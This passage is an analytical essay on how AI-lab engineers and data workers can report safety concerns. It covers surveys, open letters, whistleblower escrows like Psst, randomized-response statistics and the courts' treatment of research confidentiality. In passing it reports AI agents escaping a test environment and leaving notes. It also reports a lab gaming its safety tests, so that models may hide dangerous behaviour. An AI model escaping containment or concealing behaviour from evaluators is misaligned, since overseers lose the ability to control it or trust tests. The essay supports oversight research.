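*Behind the Face of AI* (Clara and B, 2026) comes closest to describing how a company trains a chatbot. Clara and B worked in France for Outlier, which belongs to the data contractor Scale AI. Their client was a large social media company that they don't name. They say they received real, anonymised conversations between the client's users and its chatbot. The users didn't know that strangers were reading their conversations. Clara and B wrote the replies that the chatbot should have given, and the client used them as examples for the model.

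Two Outlier workers complain in a comic that the rules kept changing and that a worker who wrote too well could be accused of using AI. If such accusations are common, some workers may be writing worse answers on purpose, and a model would then learn from those answers. This would be worth investigating, but the comic has an invented character and a dramatic ending, which make it difficult to tell which details happened. The format was still a good choice for reaching other workers and for protecting the two who made it, since Outlier's terms threaten legal action.

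Asia came to suspect that the company was using his chats to train AI companions. He also wondered whether his customers believed they were already talking to one. He interviewed seven colleagues, but they couldn't settle either question because they too saw only the workers' side of the chats. He now wants companies to disclose how such systems work and to assess their psychological effects before release.

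James Oyange, a former TikTok moderator, tried to get around NDAs by using data protection law, which in many countries lets people ask a company what data it holds on them. The company itself would answer, so nobody would have to leak anything. But in *Just Send us Pictures of Your feet*, Oyange (2026) found that firms generally refuse such requests without legal pressure. He qualified as a data protection officer and interviewed nine people in Kenya who had given AI companies images of their bodies and, in one case, records of a child's sleep.

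Other works deal with the quality of the AI systems. Miceli says a film by the Syrian annotator Yasser Alrayes and a video by a Brazilian worker called Ruba link poor training and bad conditions to the quality of AI training data. In *Mind over Moderation* (Data Workers' Inquiry, 2024), the Berlin moderators call for improvements to the AI systems that rely on their work. A second report by Gebrekidan describes TikTok's London safety staff losing their jobs to automated systems it calls inadequate. If the staff kept examples of what those systems missed, a regulator could check those examples against the platform.

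Annotators may know about AI risks even though the project produced little material on them. The project let workers choose their own questions, and people who can't sleep because of what they have watched will naturally start with that. Working conditions are also legally safer to discuss, and some workers can't see which model their labels are used to train.

One of the clearest warnings about how a company might use an AI system came from Miceli's earlier interviews, the conventional kind that she later regretted. In Bulgaria she met Syrian refugees who were labelling satellite images for surveillance drones and suspected that the images showed the region they had fled. An engineer in another country might not have recognised it. The refugees told Miceli because she was there asking about their work. None of the inquiries on the project's website appears to have set out to ask annotators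 what dangers they had noticed in a model.

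## What has been tried with engineers, and does a militant method suit them?

Several organisations have asked engineers about the dangers they see, and some engineers have raised the subject themselves in open letters. None of these efforts was co-research, though most share a few of its seven features. They give some idea of how much engineers will say and to whom.

### The Gladstone interviews

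In March 2024 the American company Gladstone AI published a report on the national security risks of advanced AI, which the State Department had commissioned. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, reports that its authors spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told him that the project had become a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who weren't convinced that their own companies would avoid a catastrophe.

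The published excerpts do not name the speakers or their companies. One person described what the paper called a "lax approach to safety", which came from a wish not to slow down. Another worried that their lab had no adequate way to contain artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most tasks at least as well as a person, though the lab thought it might build one soon. Many technical staff privately believed that a sophisticated attacker could steal their labs' models. Someone with "direct knowledge" of one lab judged that it was gaming its safety tests. A developer who knows the test questions in advance can adjust a model to pass, but this may only teach the model to hide the dangerous behaviour.

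Leaving out the companies' names protected the companies as well as the speakers. OpenAI's agents did get out of their test environment in 2026, but nobody can say whether the 2024 warning about containment concerned OpenAI or one of its rivals. The figure of 200 covers experts of all kinds, so the number of lab employees could have been a hundred or ten.

Harris said that many of the people who confided in Gladstone were deciding whether to go public, and expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they did. This is a respectable reason for silence, but it applies every year, because there will always be a more important decision ahead. It may be most persuasive to the most conscientious people.

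### The Right to Warn letter

The 13 signers of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* spoke for themselves three months later. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* notes that 16 companies had signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul less than two weeks earlier. The signers thought voluntary arrangements would not be enough, because the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and hardly any duty to share what they knew. They asked companies to accept four principles:

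- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no enforcement of existing ones
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation
- a culture of open criticism that lets current and former staff take their concerns to a wide range of people
- no retaliation against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

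The signers qualified the last demand. They accepted that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that staff should try an adequate anonymous process first once one existed. Until then, they wanted to remain free to go to the public.

OpenAI replied that its staff already had an anonymous hotline, Q&A sessions with the board and office hours with the leadership, and that it had to keep its technology from countries trying to overtake the United States. A company hotline meets only part of the second demand, since it doesn't reach a regulator or anyone independent. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* adds that OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. According to The Information, OpenAI and Anthropic have both lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that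 these could expose trade secrets.

The letter's signers wrote that companies hold information about their systems' abilities, protections and risks, but they described no incident or other example. A commentary that week was titled *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (Platformer, 2024). The question was fair, although the signers were asking for permission to answer it. Those who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Saunders (2024), who had left, told senators that September that he resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI on its own.

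In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed another letter, which Fortune (2026) presents as a sign of growing alarm among staff. That is a hundred times as many signers, and a company can't easily dismiss a group that large. But a letter with so many signers is unlikely to include facts that only a few of them know.

### AIWI's two surveys

Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, described its first survey of frontier staff in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast interview from the summer of 2025. The survey was still running, and he gave these early results:

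- About half of the respondents had little confidence in their own ability to judge a risk.
- All of them doubted that a government would understand their report or act on it.
- More than 90 percent didn't know of any organisation that supports whistleblowers. (Presumably they did not count AIWI, whose survey they were filling in.)
- 55 percent worked at a company that claimed to have an internal whistleblowing policy, but did not know that it existed.

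The value of these figures depends on how many people answered and how AIWI found them. If one employee in five trusted the government, a random group of ten would include none of those employees about 11 percent of the time. In a random group of 40, that would almost never happen. The respondents were not a random group, because AIWI spread the links partly through its own network.

The finding about self-doubt is still useful because it fits what happened at OpenAI in May 2026, when staff noticed agents leaving notes but apparently did not realize how much it mattered. One respondent, whose words AIWI rephrased, found it hard to tell whether a concern was appropriate and feared turning a minor issue into a crisis. Group discussion might help this person more than an anonymous form. Another respondent expected a formal report to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal.

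AIWI did link the survey to action by starting a campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, which it says every insider it surveyed supported. OpenAI was the only frontier company that had done so by then. When Anthropic later said it would publish its policy, Koch welcomed the fact that no regulator or scandal had forced it to, according to Transformer. The campaign may have helped, but AIWI chose and ran it, and the respondents' part ended when they submitted their answers.

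For the 2026 survey, AIWI worked with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the structure and the questions. The core part takes five minutes, and an optional extension takes another ten. AIWI asks which concerns staff could imagine raising, what stops them from speaking, how their companies evaluate concerns, and which channels they know of. AIWI doesn't appear to have published any results yet.

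The survey takes fifteen minutes, and the man from Mirafiori spent thirty times as long on the Turin group's questionnaire. Fifteen minutes is probably as much as a stranger can ask of a busy engineer, but it leaves little room for people to describe their work. Most of the survey is about whether they could speak, with much less on what they would say.

AIWI has to keep respondents anonymous and also make sure that they really work where they say. It uses four checks:

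- It recruits through particular routes, which give it a first indication of who respondents are and where they work.
- It watches for odd behaviour, such as inconsistent movement through the pages.
- It includes small questions that only someone inside the industry could answer.
- It removes contradictory responses afterwards.

These precautions are sensible, but they are in tension with AIWI's promises. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" near the top of the survey page, but says further down that it monitors metadata on survey completion. AIWI may mean only that it collects nothing that identifies a person, and timing is a reasonable way to catch a bot. But an engineer whose employer searches message logs for leakers is likely to take the promise literally, and would want to know what AIWI records and how long it keeps it.

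AIWI also tells respondents that they need not name their company. But in 2025 it gave out a separate link for each company, and the 2026 recruitment check seems to work in a similar way, so AIWI may know the employer of someone who left the question blank. An impostor can look up the answers to the insider questions if they are public, and if they are confidential, an honest respondent may break her NDA by answering.

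People who want to talk can book an interview, and AIWI advises them to use an email alias. Its advice for Outlook and iCloud is better than its advice for Gmail, which is to add "+survey" to the username. That sorts the replies but still shows the person's real address.

### The Movchan poll

Mousicos (2026) reported in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* that 82 percent of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 percent cited fear of blacklisting and 40 percent fear of losing equity. The 82 percent figure prompted several alarmed headlines in October 2026.

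The 82 percent figure comes from Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, which has an interest in a striking result. The question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so the figure would include an engineer who once let an exaggerated sales slide pass as well as one who said nothing about a failed safety test.

"AI workers" could mean researchers at Anthropic or people who add chatbots to shopping sites. If the agency used an online panel, the sample could include anyone who said they worked in AI. With only 100 respondents, chance would make the figure uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, but differences in who chose to respond could distort it far more. If 60 percent of AI workers had stayed silent at some point, and they were three times as likely as the others to answer a survey about silence, they would make up 82 percent of respondents.

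The poll deserves almost no weight as evidence about frontier labs until it is clear whom the agency sampled and how it recruited them. Many engineers plausibly stay quiet in meetings, but people in most jobs do that.

### Longer conversations

The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes a more careful study. Alessia Vlasceanu, a doctoral researcher, interviewed AI and software engineers in depth across technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. They readily identified problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, and many described safeguards they wanted but felt unable to introduce, a situation she calls "ethical awareness without ethical agency". Deadlines, tick-box compliance and rewards for speed got in the way.

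The engineers could explain this without revealing a secret, which is encouraging for an inquiry. But an engineer at a bank may have much less to hide than one at OpenAI, and people usually say they want to do the right thing. Vlasceanu plans a larger survey to test the findings.

The writer Jasmine Sun has had long conversations with frontier researchers, which she calls "AI ethnographies". According to Qureshi, she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, and almost none of them knew. They admitted it was a scary time but kept building. Because the conversations were off the record, readers depend on Sun's summary, much as Gladstone's readers depend on its excerpts.

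The table compares the three efforts that dealt most directly with frontier staff.

| Feature | Gladstone interviews | Right to Warn letter | AIWI surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared authorship | No | Yes | No |
| Access without the employer's permission | Apparently | Yes | Yes |
| Group discussion | No | Among the signers, presumably | No |
| Detailed description of the work | Short excerpts | No | Very little |
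| Long duration | Unclear | No | Two rounds, but only minutes per person |
| Return of findings to workers | A public report | The signers wrote it themselves | Early results in 2025; a report planned for 2026 |
| Link to action | Advice to the government | Four demands | AIWI's own campaign |

Of these texts, engineers controlled only the letter, which describes nothing that happened at work. Gladstone published some such descriptions but interpreted them itself.

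### What engineers do when they act together

Software workers have occasionally written inquiries of their own. In 2018 the journal Notes from Below published "Silicon Inquiry", in which Wendy Liu, a former developer, drew on her time in the technology industry, including an internship at Google, to examine the position of people like her. Like *The American Worker*, it describes one person's experience vividly but can't establish how common that experience is.

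Engineers have also taken collective action without an inquiry. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. DeepMind's British staff have since voted for a union, and this autumn some of them disputed a lifetime gag clause they found in their contracts.

The largest action at a frontier lab had the very different aim of reinstating a chief executive. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. They won within days, so frontier engineers can evidently organise faster than FIAT's workers ever did. Many of the employees were waiting for a planned sale of employees' shares at the time.

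### Are engineers on the workers' side?

The Italian researchers assumed that workers and owners wanted opposite things. That assumption looks weak for an engineer with several million dollars in company shares. If a disclosure delays a product or frightens investors, she loses money along with the company. She may also have far more in common, socially and politically, with the executives than with an annotator in Nairobi whose work she uses.

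An engineer might already own shares worth $2 million and be due to receive another $2 million over the next three years if she stays. A disclosure that cut the company's value by 2 percent would cost her $80,000, while dismissal would cost her $2 million. Equity does give her a stake in the company's success, but in this example she would lose 25 times as much by being dismissed. She faces that threat as an employee, and it puts her closer to the FIAT worker than her salary suggests.

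Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution and has donated to AIWI, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in 2022 as an outsider. He says OpenAI dropped him from the programme after he took his concerns to its board. He thinks he had it easy because he had no equity and did not depend on OpenAI for income.

Alquati also interviewed unhappy young technicians at FIAT, according to *The Renaissance of Operaismo* (2021), a reworked English translation of an article by the German collective Wildcat. The technicians were well trained and believed they could run production themselves, yet the company gave them "stupid and stupefying work". Alquati expected this mismatch to cause an explosion. Vlasceanu's engineers, who know which safeguards they want but can't introduce them, have a milder version of the same complaint.

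People who share a complaint may still have different aims. At Olivetti, assembly workers took pride in the quality of the machines and thought that they, not the official controllers, guaranteed it. Alquati argued that the company relied on this pride, which kept workers cooperating and inventing shortcuts that management turned into official improvements. A safety engineer is in a similar position if she reports a flaw, her team fixes it, and the release goes ahead on time. Alquati would have seen the company using her criticism to strengthen itself, but most safety researchers would be delighted with that outcome.

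A militant inquiry meant to turn frontier engineers against their companies has little existing support among them. An inquiry that helps them win more time for testing, or the authority to stop a run, has a much better chance, because many of them already seem to want those things. Engineers and annotators could both support a demand for more time, even if they agreed on little else.

### Whose question is it?

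If AI safety researchers start an inquiry because they fear human extinction, the engineers may have other worries. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports on a University College London survey that reached more than 4,000 AI researchers, and concludes that the existential threat is not what concerns most of them.

Other surveys seem to point the other way. Fortune cites a 2022 poll of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 percent. When the question mentioned humanity losing control of AI, the typical answer rose to 10 percent, even though a disaster caused that way can't be more likely than a disaster from any cause. People who rarely think about extinction may still give a number if asked, and the number depends partly on the wording. An outsider who writes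 the question can therefore create some of the concern he later reports.

There is a good case for calling such a project extractive. The engineers would take the risk, while the safety researchers would choose the topic, publish the results and perhaps use them to raise money. The Olivetti activists refused to help with research on those terms. A study of extinction could also miss the engineers' real complaint, which may be that nobody rewards careful testing.

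The opposing argument is that the public has a claim to this knowledge. An inquiry into wages can let the workers set the agenda because the wages are theirs. But if a model could help somebody make a weapon, the people in danger are mostly strangers, and the engineers have no special right to decide that nobody should ask about it. It is also not obvious that extracting knowledge from a well-paid engineer is the same wrong as extracting it from an annotator paid $1.50 an hour. Some engineers joined their companies because of these risks, so they already share the outsider's question.

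The second argument justifies asking the question, but not taking control of the answers from people who could lose their jobs or be sued over them. Safety researchers could set the subject openly, let engineers add or decline questions, and give each person a veto over what the group shares with outsiders. They would owe annotators more, because an annotator who describes a gap in the rating rules would benefit just as much from a safer model if she kept quiet.

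### Who is the expert?

Alquati came to think that the early Italian inquiries had failed to close the gap between researchers and workers. According to Wildcat, he wrote in 1975 that the group had used individual workers as sources of information, which it then processed outside the factory. The sociology students did the first interviews; the other members didn't feel ready. Liliana Lanzardo, who took part, recalled that only the interviewers understood the process. Workers and researchers came closer to equality in small companies, where they produced newspapers together.

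His remedy was to train the workers in research. At a frontier lab, the researcher may need training more than the engineers do. If an engineer tells him that an evaluation used an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of a model from partway through training), he has to know whether that is routine or alarming. If he doesn't, he can't ask the right follow-up question, and she could mislead him without lying. Some of the people best able to follow her are former lab employees, but they too have NDAs and old friends at the labs.

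The engineer needs an outsider's help too. AIWI's results suggest that technical knowledge doesn't make people confident about which risks matter, and an engineer who sees one team's work knows little about how other companies do the same job. An outsider can compare accounts, notice when two people are repeating the same rumour, and ask naive questions. Alquati asked Olivetti's workers who actually did the quality control and what purpose the controllers served, and some of them investigated. An outsider who asks a room of engineers "Who actually decides that a model is safe enough?" might prompt them to do the same, provided that he then lets them look for the answer.

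### Does taking sides damage the results?

A company that dislikes a report will look for reasons to dismiss it, such as the researcher having handed out leaflets at the gate. Campaigning can also skew who responds. On the page where it recruits respondents, AIWI mentions that it is building a coalition against preemption, which would let federal law override state laws on AI. Engineers who favour a single federal law may close the page when they read this, and the survey will then understate disagreement within the companies.

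Apoorv Agarwal, a doctoral researcher at AIWI's partner Coventry University, also has firm views. In the university's *AI Whistleblowers* (2026), he calls whistleblowers "regulators of last resort" and wants them to receive strong financial incentives. His best example is a leaked Meta document. Outsiders had thought the company's chatbot was malfunctioning when it held romantic conversations with children, until the document showed that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved rules allowing such conversations. The example is persuasive regardless of Agarwal's politics because it rests on a document.

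Partisans can also see what they hope to see. Wildcat criticises the workerists' habit of looking for a "central figure" who would lead the class struggle. The inquiries had drawn attention to the skilled young technicians, but unskilled migrants from the rural south, whom the researchers had not studied much, turned out to be important in the strikes. A safety researcher who is certain that the danger lies in hacking, for example, might likewise fail to interview the team that works on companionship chatbots.

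On the other hand, a researcher's commitment gets people to talk, as it did at Olivetti. An engineer with something to lose may prefer someone who shares her worry to someone with no opinion. Neutral outsiders are also scarce. Evaluators depend on the company for future access, and after OpenAI's dismissals in October, even the approved safety organisations may seem risky to talk to.

Open partisanship probably makes readers doubt percentages more than particular facts. If an activist reports that most engineers are frightened, readers have to trust his choice of engineers. If he reports that a company tested one version of a model and released another, readers who can check the claim can ignore his opinions. But an NDA often covers the details needed for a check, such as the version and the date. If a researcher has to leave them out, readers must rely on his reputation, so he has to avoid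 looking as partisan as Alquati did.

### Mapping the workplace

One way to look less partisan is to drop the politics and keep the technique. AngryWorkers, the collective that translated Wildcat's article, complains in its introduction that academics have already done this. It argues that they have reduced workers' inquiry to "a more elaborate method of 'workplace mapping'", a search for a company's weak spots and choke points that they can offer to unions. AngryWorkers accepts that such maps are useful in a dispute, but thinks the original purpose was to show workers the limits of any single dispute and the need for wider political organisation.

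A map would be a considerable achievement for AI safety. Even a simple account of which team watched the agents, who could stop a run and who received the alerts might have helped OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. The map would need more careful handling than the Turin risk maps, because a list of the few people who can halt a training run or open the model's files would also interest a foreign intelligence service.

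AngryWorkers' complaint still partly applies here. Engineers at one company might use such a map to win two more weeks for safety tests, then lose them as soon as a competitor announced a release date. Staff at a single lab can't do much about that, however accurately they describe their work, and NDAs make it hard for them to compare notes with staff at other labs.

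## Can an inquiry hide its sources and still be believed?

If an engineer tells an inquiry that her lab ran a safety test on one version of a model and released another, readers can't check her story unless they know which test, which version and when. But the company can use the same facts to identify her.

### From 3,000 people to four

Suppose the lab has 3,000 employees. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

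| What the report says about the source | Employees who fit | What readers gain |
|---|---|---|
| She works at the lab | 3,000 | Very little |
| She is on the team that tests for dangerous abilities | 60 | A reason to think she would know |
| She is a senior engineer | 15 | A reason to trust her judgement |
| She was at the meeting about the test on 12 March | 4 | A date to compare with the company's account |

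None of these details looks dangerous alone, but together they narrow the possible sources to four people. The company can question all four, or check which of them opened the test results. If only one of the four is a woman, the word "she" is enough to identify her.

A fact that applies to half the staff halves the list of possible sources, so twelve unrelated facts of that kind would be enough to identify one person among 3,000. An hour's interview contains far more than twelve. Several of the annotators used pseudonyms and altered voices, but these don't hide the identifying facts in what a person says.

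A source's safety depends more on how many people know a fact than on the size of the company. If 400 employees received an email with the test date, the date is fairly safe to print. Researchers could ask a source how many colleagues know each detail and leave out any that fewer than 50 know. They would still have to check combinations of details, since two groups of 50 may have only one member in common. Their estimates will also be rough, because only the company has the calendars and access logs.

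Even publishing only the number of complaints can expose someone who complained. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) considers what would happen if Yale published its number of harassment complaints. A law professor who had just harassed a student would learn very little from one more complaint across the whole university, but he might infer from one more at the law school that she had reported him. The paper recommends publishing such figures on fixed dates, so that the timing reveals less. An inquiry could do this too, although a report delayed by half a year may describe a model that nobody uses any more.

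### Answers that nobody can read individually

If an inquiry only needs to know how common a concern is, it can collect answers that don't reveal what any one person thinks. In *Randomized Response* (1965), the statistician Stanley Warner proposed doing this with a spinner.

Suppose the question is "Has your team skipped a required safety test in the past year?" Each engineer spins a spinner where nobody else can see it. With probability *p* it lands on an instruction to answer truthfully, and otherwise on an instruction to give the opposite answer. If somebody later confronts her with her "yes", she can say the spinner landed on the second instruction.

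Let π be the share of engineers whose true answer is yes. Some of the recorded yeses come from these engineers answering truthfully, and the others come from engineers whose true answer is no but who had to reverse it. The expected share of yeses, λ, is therefore:

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)π

The researchers know *p*, because they made the spinner, and they can count the yeses. Solving for π gives their estimate, where λ̂ is the share of yeses they actually counted:

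π̂ = (λ̂ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

This works for any *p* except one half, at which the answers contain no information. For *n* people answering independently, the variance of λ̂ is λ(1 − λ)/n. Dividing by 2p − 1 to get π̂ divides the variance by the square of that number:

Var(π̂) = λ(1 − λ) / [n(2p − 1)²] = π(1 − π)/n + p(1 − p) / [n(2p − 1)²]

The term π(1 − π)/n is the sampling error that a direct question would also have, and the remainder is the error added by the spinner.

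With 100 engineers, *p* = 0.75 and a true share of 30 percent, about 40 would say yes. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / (100 × 0.25)), or about 0.098, compared with 0.046 if everyone answered a direct question honestly. The result would be uncertain by about 19 percentage points either way, and the researchers would need about 460 engineers to match the precision of 100 honest direct answers.

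A leaked answer proves little. An employer who knew that 30 percent of the engineers had seen a skipped test, and who saw one engineer's "yes", could calculate a 56 percent chance (0.225/0.4) that she really had seen one. But the protection weakens if the researchers keep asking. If her true answer stayed the same and she said yes four months in a row, with a new spin each time, the chance would rise to 97 percent.

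The method is nearly useless for a single team. If three engineers out of ten have seen a skipped test, the researchers should expect four yeses. But if none of them has, the spinner alone will produce four or more yeses 22 percent of the time. If only two people say yes, the estimated share who have seen a skipped test is minus 10 percent, which is impossible.

It also leaves out the details needed to fix the problem. The researchers might learn that about a third of a lab's engineers had seen a team skip a test, but not which test, who approved the decision or whether it mattered. A regulator could reasonably open an investigation on that basis, but couldn't tell the company what to fix.

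### When people don't trust the spinner

People have to follow the spinner's instructions, and many don't like saying "yes" to something that isn't true. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (Vosgerau, 2018) reports nine experiments on such methods. Some respondents feared that researchers would read an innocent answer as a confession. In several experiments, the methods produced lower estimates than direct questions did, and some estimates were negative.

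Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* why this could get worse at a workplace that uses the method regularly. If frightened workers refuse to give a false yes, a yes becomes more incriminating, which frightens more workers. They instead tried what they call hard garbling, in which workers just answer and the survey system records a random subset of the responses as complaints, whatever the workers said.

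They tested this by phone with 2,245 workers at two plants of a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. When interviewers asked directly, 1.8 percent of workers reported sexual harassment by their supervisor, 1.5 percent reported physical harassment, and 9.9 percent reported threats. With hard garbling, the first two rates nearly quadrupled and the rate for threats rose by 45 percent, after correction for the false complaints.

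This is the best evidence that deniability can get frightened workers to speak, though nobody had an independent record of the harassment to compare with their answers. An engineer using a spinner can see for herself that her answer is ambiguous, but with hard garbling she has to trust that whoever runs the computer really did alter some answers and didn't keep the originals. The clothing company's managers had also agreed to the survey, whereas an inquiry without an AI company's permission would have to find its respondents some other way.

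The researchers also tried leaving out the names of workers' teams and supervisors. This made no significant difference, perhaps because workers assumed the company could find them anyway. Chatting about family and hobbies first didn't help much either. Alquati's long conversations at Olivetti might have earned more trust than a friendly phone call, but nobody tested that.

### Holding a report until someone else speaks

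To collect people's accounts as well as a number, an inquiry could use an information escrow, in which a third party holds a person's report and releases it only under conditions fixed in advance. Ayres and Unkovic worked out a version for reporting sexual harassment at universities. A student deposits her account of what a professor did, and the escrow service keeps it confidential until someone else reports the same professor. It then sends both accounts to the authorities.

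The escrow is meant to help people who would support a complaint but don't want to make the first one. Ayres and Unkovic borrow an image from economics, of hungry penguins on the edge of an ice floe who each wait for another to dive first in case there is a killer whale. Nobody has to know which student went first. The students also don't know whether anyone else has deposited an account, so similar details in two accounts are good evidence, unless the students planned them together. Each account is also recorded soon after the event, when memories are fresh.

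Ayres and Unkovic simulated whether the escrow would lead to more investigations, using guesses they had collected informally from professors and students. The chance that a harasser would face an investigation rose from 27.3 to 31.2 percent. About three-quarters of the deposited reports never found a match, and 97 percent didn't when the rule required three reports. When they assumed that most victims would otherwise complain directly, the escrow slightly reduced investigations, because some people who would have spoken openly deposited a report and waited.

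These figures rest on guesswork, but it makes sense that an escrow is most useful where silence is normal and several people have seen the same thing. Among the garment workers, if at least one person on a team reported sexual harassment, there was only an 8 percent chance that a second had too. A rule requiring two reports from the same team would have missed most of these cases. A skipped safety test usually has more witnesses, but an engineer who notices something odd in a training log may be the only person who looked at it.

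Someone, such as a company investigator hunting for a leaker, could also make a false deposit to find out whether a real one exists. Ayres and Unkovic would therefore send matched reports to the authorities instead of introducing the depositors to each other. They would also stop people from withdrawing a deposit for a year or two, although anyone could go ahead alone at any time.

### Psst's digital safe

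In January 2025 a nonprofit called Psst opened an escrow for technology and government workers. Its co-founder Jennifer Gibson, a whistleblower lawyer, told TIME that if one tech worker is concerned about what a company is doing, others probably are too, "but nobody wants to be first".

A worker writes a description of her concern in Psst's online safe, which encrypts it. According to Psst's terms, she then chooses one of three options:

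- Psst's lawyers contact her only if her report matches another one.
- The lawyers receive it immediately and advise her.
- Nobody reads it, and she keeps it as a dated record in case she needs it later.

A worker who reports a concern to Psst can label her report with her organisation, her department and the type of concern. Psst's lawyers compare these labels by hand. If two reports seem to match, a lawyer decrypts them to check, then contacts each person separately to discuss her legal options. Neither learns who the other is unless the other agrees. Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* explains that, if they decide to go further, Psst can help them take a joint account to a regulator or a member of Congress. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Psst can also help them take it to a reporter its staff trust.

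People who ask Psst to contact them also confirm that they are seeking legal advice. This is clever because it gives the conversation a legal privilege that a researcher couldn't offer. The drawback is that only the lawyers, not the depositors, look for the pattern. Psst is also limited in whom it can help. AIWI lists Psst's lawyers as admitted in California, New York and Washington, DC, and says that Psst doesn't focus on individual labour disputes, though it will refer people elsewhere. An annotator in Nairobi would probably need another lawyer.

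Several things could go wrong. Two engineers may label the same failure differently. One of OpenAI's staff might have filed the Hugging Face break-in under "security" and another under "misalignment". TIME points out that a lawyer holds the key to the encrypted reports and that an opponent could sue to get it. Psst warns visitors that their employer may already have logged the visit if they are using a work device or network.

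Psst also has to verify that a depositor works where she says she does. AIWI's staff survey checks this partly with insider questions. In *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst*, Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab describes the stricter checks it has built for Psst. In one, the worker receives a unique shopping list and emails it from her work account. The email's digital signature proves that it came from the company. In another, a browser plug-in confirms that her LinkedIn profile shows a verified work address, without collecting her name.

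Emailing a shopping list from a work account is an ingenious check, but the company's mail server would still have a record that an employee sent it to a stranger. A third check confirms that the employee is connecting from her employer's network while disguising where the connection goes, but Psst tells people to avoid that network altogether. The LinkedIn check seems the safest of the three, at least for someone who already has a verified profile.

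ASML has also built a prototype in which the lawyer would no longer hold the key. It splits each encrypted report into fragments and stores them on independent servers, which release them only after enough reports with the same company and issue labels have arrived. Opening a report early would require getting into several servers. But one of ASML's example labels is "AI safety", so two unrelated complaints about the same lab could trigger each other's release. If the threshold were two, a fake complaint could also release a real one, which makes the employment checks more important.

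In one of Psst's first cases, a group of former Microsoft employees disclosed that the company was pitching its AI to oil firms while promoting it as a way to cut emissions. Gibson says that because they acted as a group, Microsoft couldn't immediately tell who had supplied the information. This supports speaking as a group, but it doesn't show that the safe can connect strangers, since these people were already a group. Psst doesn't appear to have published how many deposits have been matched.

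### When a court wants the recordings

In 2001 Boston College began the Belfast Project, which recorded interviews with former members of paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland. The project somewhat resembled co-research, since one of its interviewers, Anthony McIntyre, had been in the Irish Republican Army (IRA) himself. The college replaced the interviewees' names with codes and kept the recordings in a secure room of its library. Only the librarian and the project's director, the journalist Ed Moloney, were to have access to the key to the codes.

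The federal appeals court ruling *In re Request from the United Kingdom* (1st Cir. 2012) shows how the promise of confidentiality grew broader. Before the project started, the librarian warned Moloney that he couldn't guarantee the college could resist a court order. Moloney's contract promised interviewees protection only "to the extent American law allows". The form interviewees signed left those words out and said that "the ultimate power of release shall rest with me".

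In 2010 Moloney published a book and released a film based on two of the interviews, after both men interviewed had died. News reports in Northern Ireland revealed that Dolours Price, a former IRA member, had spoken to researchers at a university in the Boston area. The next year, British authorities investigating the 1972 abduction and murder of Jean McConville asked the United States for help, and American officials demanded the recordings. Their demand identified Price by name, so the codes did not protect her.

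The court rejected Moloney and McIntyre's attempt to stop the handover. It held that, in criminal proceedings, breaking a researcher's promise of confidentiality is not in itself a legally recognised injury. After the college appealed over the other interviews, the First Circuit confirmed that judges could at least check which recordings were relevant (*In re Request from the United Kingdom*, 2013).

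Few reasons for a court order are as strong as a murder investigation. An AI company trying to find out who broke an NDA would more likely bring a civil case, and the same court has been more protective of researchers in those. In 1998 it refused to make two professors give Microsoft their notes of interviews with staff at its rival Netscape, partly because Microsoft could question the staff directly. But a company seeking an anonymous engineer's name could argue that only the researchers had it. Academics also can't count on the state laws that shield journalists' sources. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, those laws generally don't cover academics and don't apply in federal court.

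Some American researchers have much stronger protection from a certificate of confidentiality, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and several other federal health agencies issue. NINDS's *Privacy Protection*, a page from NIH's institute for neurological disorders, says that qualifying NIH-funded studies have received one automatically since 2017. The certificate allows researchers to refuse to identify participants in any civil, criminal, administrative or legislative proceeding. The NIH text in LIU's *Information on Certificates of Confidentiality from the NIH website* goes further and forbids researchers to disclose identifying information even under a subpoena. The protection also covers material that carries even a very small risk of identifying somebody when combined with other data, which is the problem with the engineer at the March meeting.

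She probably couldn't get this protection. Brandeis University's *Certificates of Confidentiality* explains that researchers without NIH funding may apply, but only for health-related studies that fit an institute's mission. Research into content moderators' trauma might well qualify, but research into whether a lab repeated a safety test almost certainly wouldn't. Even with a certificate, researchers could reveal a participant's identity by publishing too much about her, and a court in London or Nairobi would not have to respect the certificate.

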